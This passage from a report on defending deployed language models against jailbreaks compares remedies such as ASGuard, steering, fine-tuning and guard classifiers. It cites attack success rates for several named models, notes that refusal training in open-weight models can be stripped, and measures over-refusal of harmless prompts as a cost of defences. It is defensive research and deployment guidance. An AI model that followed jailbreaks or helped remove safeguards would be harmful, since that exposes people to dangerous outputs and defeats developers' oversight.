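Park and colleagues compared several remedies for one simple rewording attack. They fine-tuned each model on ordinary chat mixed with refusals of the attack. Refusals made up 5% or 30% of the examples. They also tested a fixed steering vector and their own method, ASGuard. ASGuard finds the attention heads involved in successful attacks, learns to rescale their output, fine-tunes the model with the rescaling in place, and then removes the rescaling. Each cell below gives the attack's success rate, then the share of difficult but harmless prompts that the model refused.

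| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 42% / 28.9% | 51% / 12.9% | 38% / 70.5% | 28% / 43.5% |
| Fixed steering | 41% / 29.7% | 46% / 12.8% | 34% / 70.7% | 22% / 43.2% |
| Fine-tuning, 5% refusals | 21% / 50.8% | 47% / 38.8% | 0% / 89.0% | 21% / 57.9% |
| Fine-tuning, 30% refusals | 3% / 80.3% | 0% / 98.5% | 0% / 94.9% | 8% / 91.8% |
| ASGuard | 8% / 66.8% | 8% / 70.5% | 19% / 88.0% | 9% / 69.2% |

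Fine-tuning on the 30% mix stopped the attack completely on Qwen, but the model then refused nearly every harmless prompt in the test. The 5% mix hardly helped Qwen, and on Gemma it stopped the attack but cut the MMLU score from 72.2% to 43.1%. A recipe that suits one model may therefore fail on another, which is also true of steering.

Steering had little effect, good or bad. However, Park and colleagues used a fixed vector from each model's last layer. AdaSteer, which adjusts the steering strength for each prompt, did far better against different attacks on three of the same models. The test also favours the trained methods, because the training and test prompts appear to come from the same list of 100 harmful goals.

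Fine-tuning can make a model more or less cautious. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to resist gibberish suffixes, the attack's success rate fell from 15% to 2% and refusals of harmless prompts fell from 28.9% to 2.3%. But refusals of plainly toxic prompts also fell, from 88.5% to 66.1%, which a developer who measured only attack success and over-refusal would have missed.

Training a model against one attack can also protect it against others, which a narrow patch may not do. The Llama model that ASGuard hardened against the rewording attack also became more resistant to two other kinds of attack, with attack success rates falling from 15% to 1% and from 30% to 15%. A developer who can do light fine-tuning should therefore try it, but should expect testing to take more effort than training.

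### Closing a new hole within hours

A developer who has just learned of a new jailbreak has no time for all that testing. Peng and colleagues studied how well a service can adapt after seeing only a few successful examples. They used six kinds of attack against GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind Llama Guard 2. From the observed examples, another language model wrote 1,000 similar prompts for each kind of attack. Five defences then used these prompts in different ways:

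- A language model writes text-matching rules that catch the attacks and spare ordinary prompts.
- The guard sees the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt.
- A language model writes an instruction for the software to append to every prompt.
- A simple classifier learns to separate attacks from ordinary prompts, using numerical summaries of the text.
- The developer fine-tunes the guard.

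The first three need no gradients. None of the five changes the protected model, so they would suit a rented model too.

Fine-tuning the guard after one example of each kind of attack cut attack success by 99.6% on average and the success of altered versions by 93.6%. Peng and colleagues adjusted the guard's threshold to keep its original refusal rate, and refusals of ordinary prompts rose only slightly.

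Text-matching rules also cut attack success more than 15-fold after one example, but they did much worse against altered versions of the attack. Showing the guard similar attacks held up better when attackers changed their approach. Writing more variants of each observed attack helped the fine-tuned guard a lot, but using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

Newer work supports the general approach. *AdaptiveGuard* treats unfamiliar prompts as possible new attacks and retrains its guard on them. It stopped every attack of a new kind after a median of two updates, while Llama Guard needed twice as many under the same procedure. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard with 1.7 billion parameters that was updated in six rounds in a real service. Each round starts with a confirmed failure. Software agents then write matching harmful and harmless examples,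 concentrated where the current guard makes mistakes, retrain the guard and decide what to do next.

The evidence therefore favours first adding a matching rule and giving the guard the new examples, both of which the developer can do in the first hours after a new attack. The developer can then replace the temporary rule with a fine-tuned guard, once that guard has been tested on ordinary traffic. Steering and weight edits are poorly suited to emergencies because both need new tuning and affect far more than the new attack.

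All this depends on somebody noticing the attack. Peng and colleagues assume the operator can identify successful jailbreaks after the answers have gone out. If an attacker obtains 20 harmful answers an hour, and the operator takes six hours to notice and two more to respond, the attacker gets 160 answers. That may be tolerable if the answers are rude jokes, but even one could be too many if it contains a missing step in making a weapon.

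### A business that rents a model

A business that uses a model through an API can filter prompts, add instructions and check finished answers. Its choice of model may matter most. In Luo and Han's tests without added defences, one attack succeeded on 98% of goals with GPT-4o and 60% with Claude Sonnet 4. Another succeeded on 87% with GPT-4o and 12% with Claude Sonnet 4.

However, no rented model is completely secure. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the research group FAR.AI tested two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks. An advantage of renting is that the provider can patch such vulnerabilities for all its customers at once.

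For a developer who cannot retrain, the evidence favours guard models over longer safety prompts. In Luo and Han's tests, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two guards that checked finished answers, cut attack success by 83.7% and lowered utility by 7.4%. If the provider already runs good classifiers, the developer may gain more from a guard that enforces the developer's own rules, such as keeping a bank's assistant away from medical questions, than from a general one.

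A business also has a selfish reason to filter. Luo and Han note that providers may apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated policy violations. A few abusive users could make the service worse for everyone else on the same account.

### A host of someone else's open-weight model

A company that hosts an open-weight model gets no such protection from the model's developer. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights locally, as a host would, instead of using DeepSeek's own service.

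DeepSeek's later V4-Pro model blocked every plain harmful request in FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, but jailbreaks still succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. A host that tested only plain requests before launch would have missed this weakness.

Some open models are less fragile. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious cybersecurity requests, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models did.

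GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved developing software exploits with tools. The Next Web reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit, also found no refusals on its offensive-cyber and biology tasks. The wording probably explains the difference from the 30 malicious requests, since CAISI's exploit tasks did not state a malicious purpose. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) similarly found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated company network.

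These comparisons partly reflect safeguards that a host could add. CAISI tested the US models with their developers' outside safeguards on, including classifiers for particular subjects, but tested GLM-5.2 with only its trained refusals. A guard could therefore close some of the gap on malicious requests. It would probably help less with exploit tasks that look like ordinary security work, so a host should also limit which users can use powerful tools.

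The risk from misuse is growing as open models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap between leading open and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

A host can use all five approaches, and usually light fine-tuning too. The evidence favours starting with guards on prompts and answers, then adding adjustable steering or checks during generation if the guards miss too much. General pruning offers little benefit. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) recommends monitoring, regular attack tests and guards that consider the whole conversation. It comes from Cisco, which sells security products, but the advice fits the independent evidence. Guards are also getting smaller. Mistral says its Shieldstral classifier, which checks text and images against rules in plain language,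 matches models seven times its size.

### A device with no room for a guard model

Some models run on phones, in cars or on factory machines, where memory is scarce. At two bytes per parameter, WildGuard needs about 14 gigabytes and a guard with 1.7 billion parameters needs about 3.4. Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters and needs less than 0.2 gigabytes, so a device without room for a large guard can often still hold a small one.

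Methods without a second model can also use extra memory. Si and colleagues measured the peak memory use of Llama 2 7B with each method during a conversation benchmark. Subtracting the undefended model's peak gives each method's extra memory use.

| Method | Extra peak memory | Input tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 86 |
| Refusal steering | 0.10 GB | 86 |
| Plain safety prompt | 0.17 GB | 216 |
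| Goal-priority prompt | 0.72 GB | 896 |
| ROSE | 1.00 GB | 410 |

The goal-priority prompt needs more extra memory than a tiny guard, because the model must store results for about 800 more tokens. A weight edit such as ROSI needs no extra memory. For a very small device, the evidence favours a tiny guard first, followed by adjustable steering or a weight edit if tests on the device show a benefit. A fixed refusal vector saves memory, but its results are too unreliable to recommend it.

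Nobody can watch an offline device for repeated attacks or send it a new rule until it reconnects. The manufacturer should therefore judge the device by how often attacks succeed after many attempts, and leave out any abilities it does not need.

### A publisher of open weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights loses control over the copies people download. AISI points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, and that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. The other training-free methods give the developer no more control over downloaded copies.

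The objection that these defences give false reassurance is strongest for open-weight models. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* concludes that guardrails can probably be removed from every open-weight model, so a dangerous release may be impossible to undo. CAISI likewise treats its jailbreak results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

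A publisher can still help honest hosts by supplying a tested guard, recommended settings and results with and without them. A weight edit may also prevent some casual misuse. But before deciding whether to release a model, the publisher should assess what it could do once somebody removes its refusals.

### Whether a training-free change counts as a modification in law

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, and a company that modifies somebody else's model can become a provider itself. According to the law firm Freshfields, the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission assumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training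 computation, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models.

Training-free changes fall far below this. Running 100 prompts of 50 tokens through a model with 8 billion parameters, to find a steering vector or an edit, takes about

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 5{,}000 = 8 \times 10^{13}$$

operations. That is about 400 million times less than the lower of the two thresholds. The light fine-tuning in the earlier example is still more than a million times below it. An outside filter doesn't modify the model at all.

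The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats the threshold as decisive. It says that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that their duties then cover only the modification. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reads the Commission's guidelines as calling for a case-by-case assessment, in which the threshold creates a presumption. Even on that reading, an edit that makes a model refuse more requests seems unlikely to count as a significant change.

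Computation is a poor measure of what an edit does, though, because removing refusals can take as little of it as strengthening them. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an outside study for the Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose judging a modified model by how its behaviour changes. Under such a rule, a weight edit that takes little computation could matter more than a long but harmless training run.

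For a host that stays below the threshold, Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that the original provider usually keeps the duties for the model, unless the host markets the modified model under its own name or trademark. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes an exception for developers that explicitly exclude the EU market, so a European host should check the licence before choosing a model.

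The host also has duties for the system it builds around the model, whether or not it changes the weights, and these duties depend on how the system is used. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, and adopted final guidelines on transparency in July. A defence that blocks or changes answers belongs in the system's records even if it does not change the model's legal status.

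### A worked choice for one host

Suppose a European software company wants to host an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters as a customer-support assistant and expects 20,000 requests a day. It has one 48 GB GPU and no budget for retraining. The assistant has no access to tools or secret information.

The model takes up 16 gigabytes. Luo and Han's four-guard combination would need another 70, so it doesn't fit. Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard together need about 14, which leaves 18 for conversations in progress. The company can use the same copy of WildGuard to check both prompts and answers. Checking answers should help against the rewriting attack that often got past the two input guards but rarely got past guards on the answers. Luo and Han do not report results for this arrangement, so the company has to test it.

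The company decides that it can tolerate wrongly blocking 0.5% of ordinary requests, or about 100 a day. Before release it runs the following tests on the exact version of the model that it will serve, with the same compression and randomness settings:

1. It sends 3,000 ordinary requests from its old support logs and accepts the guards if they block no more than eight. If the true rate were 0.5%, they would block 15 on average, and eight or fewer only about 4% of the time.
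2. It tries copied jailbreaks on 200 harmful goals, including some that unfold over several turns, and accepts at most ten successes. People check every answer that an automatic judge marks as harmful.
3. It runs an automatic search that receives the guards' verdicts and gets 100 attempts per goal. The company has no realistic hope of stopping every attack here. It uses the result to decide what the assistant must never have access to, such as customer accounts.
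4. It repeats the first two tests with each guard switched off in turn, to see what each one contributes.

If the guards block too many ordinary requests, the company raises their thresholds and repeats the tests. If too many jailbreaks get through, it adds steering with adjustable strength, which needs little memory, and tests again. If that also fails, the next option is light fine-tuning on rented hardware, with separate prompts for training and testing.

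After release, the company reviews 200 randomly chosen blocked requests each week. It estimates the rate of wrongful blocks as

$$\text{share of requests blocked} \times \text{share of reviewed blocks that were harmless} .$$

If the guards block 0.9% of requests and 140 of the 200 blocked requests reviewed turn out to be harmless, the rate of wrongly blocked requests is $0.9\% \times 0.7 = 0.63\%$, which is above the 0.5% limit. The company then adjusts the thresholds. If the rate stays above the limit for a second week, the company withdraws the guard responsible and restores the last configuration that passed all the tests.

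The company also takes the assistant offline if a new jailbreak reliably produces seriously harmful answers and a rule or a few examples for the guard do not stop it within 24 hours. The assistant stays offline until something stops the jailbreak. When a new version of the model arrives, the company runs the tests again with each defence off, and keeps only the defences that still stop attacks the model would not refuse by itself.
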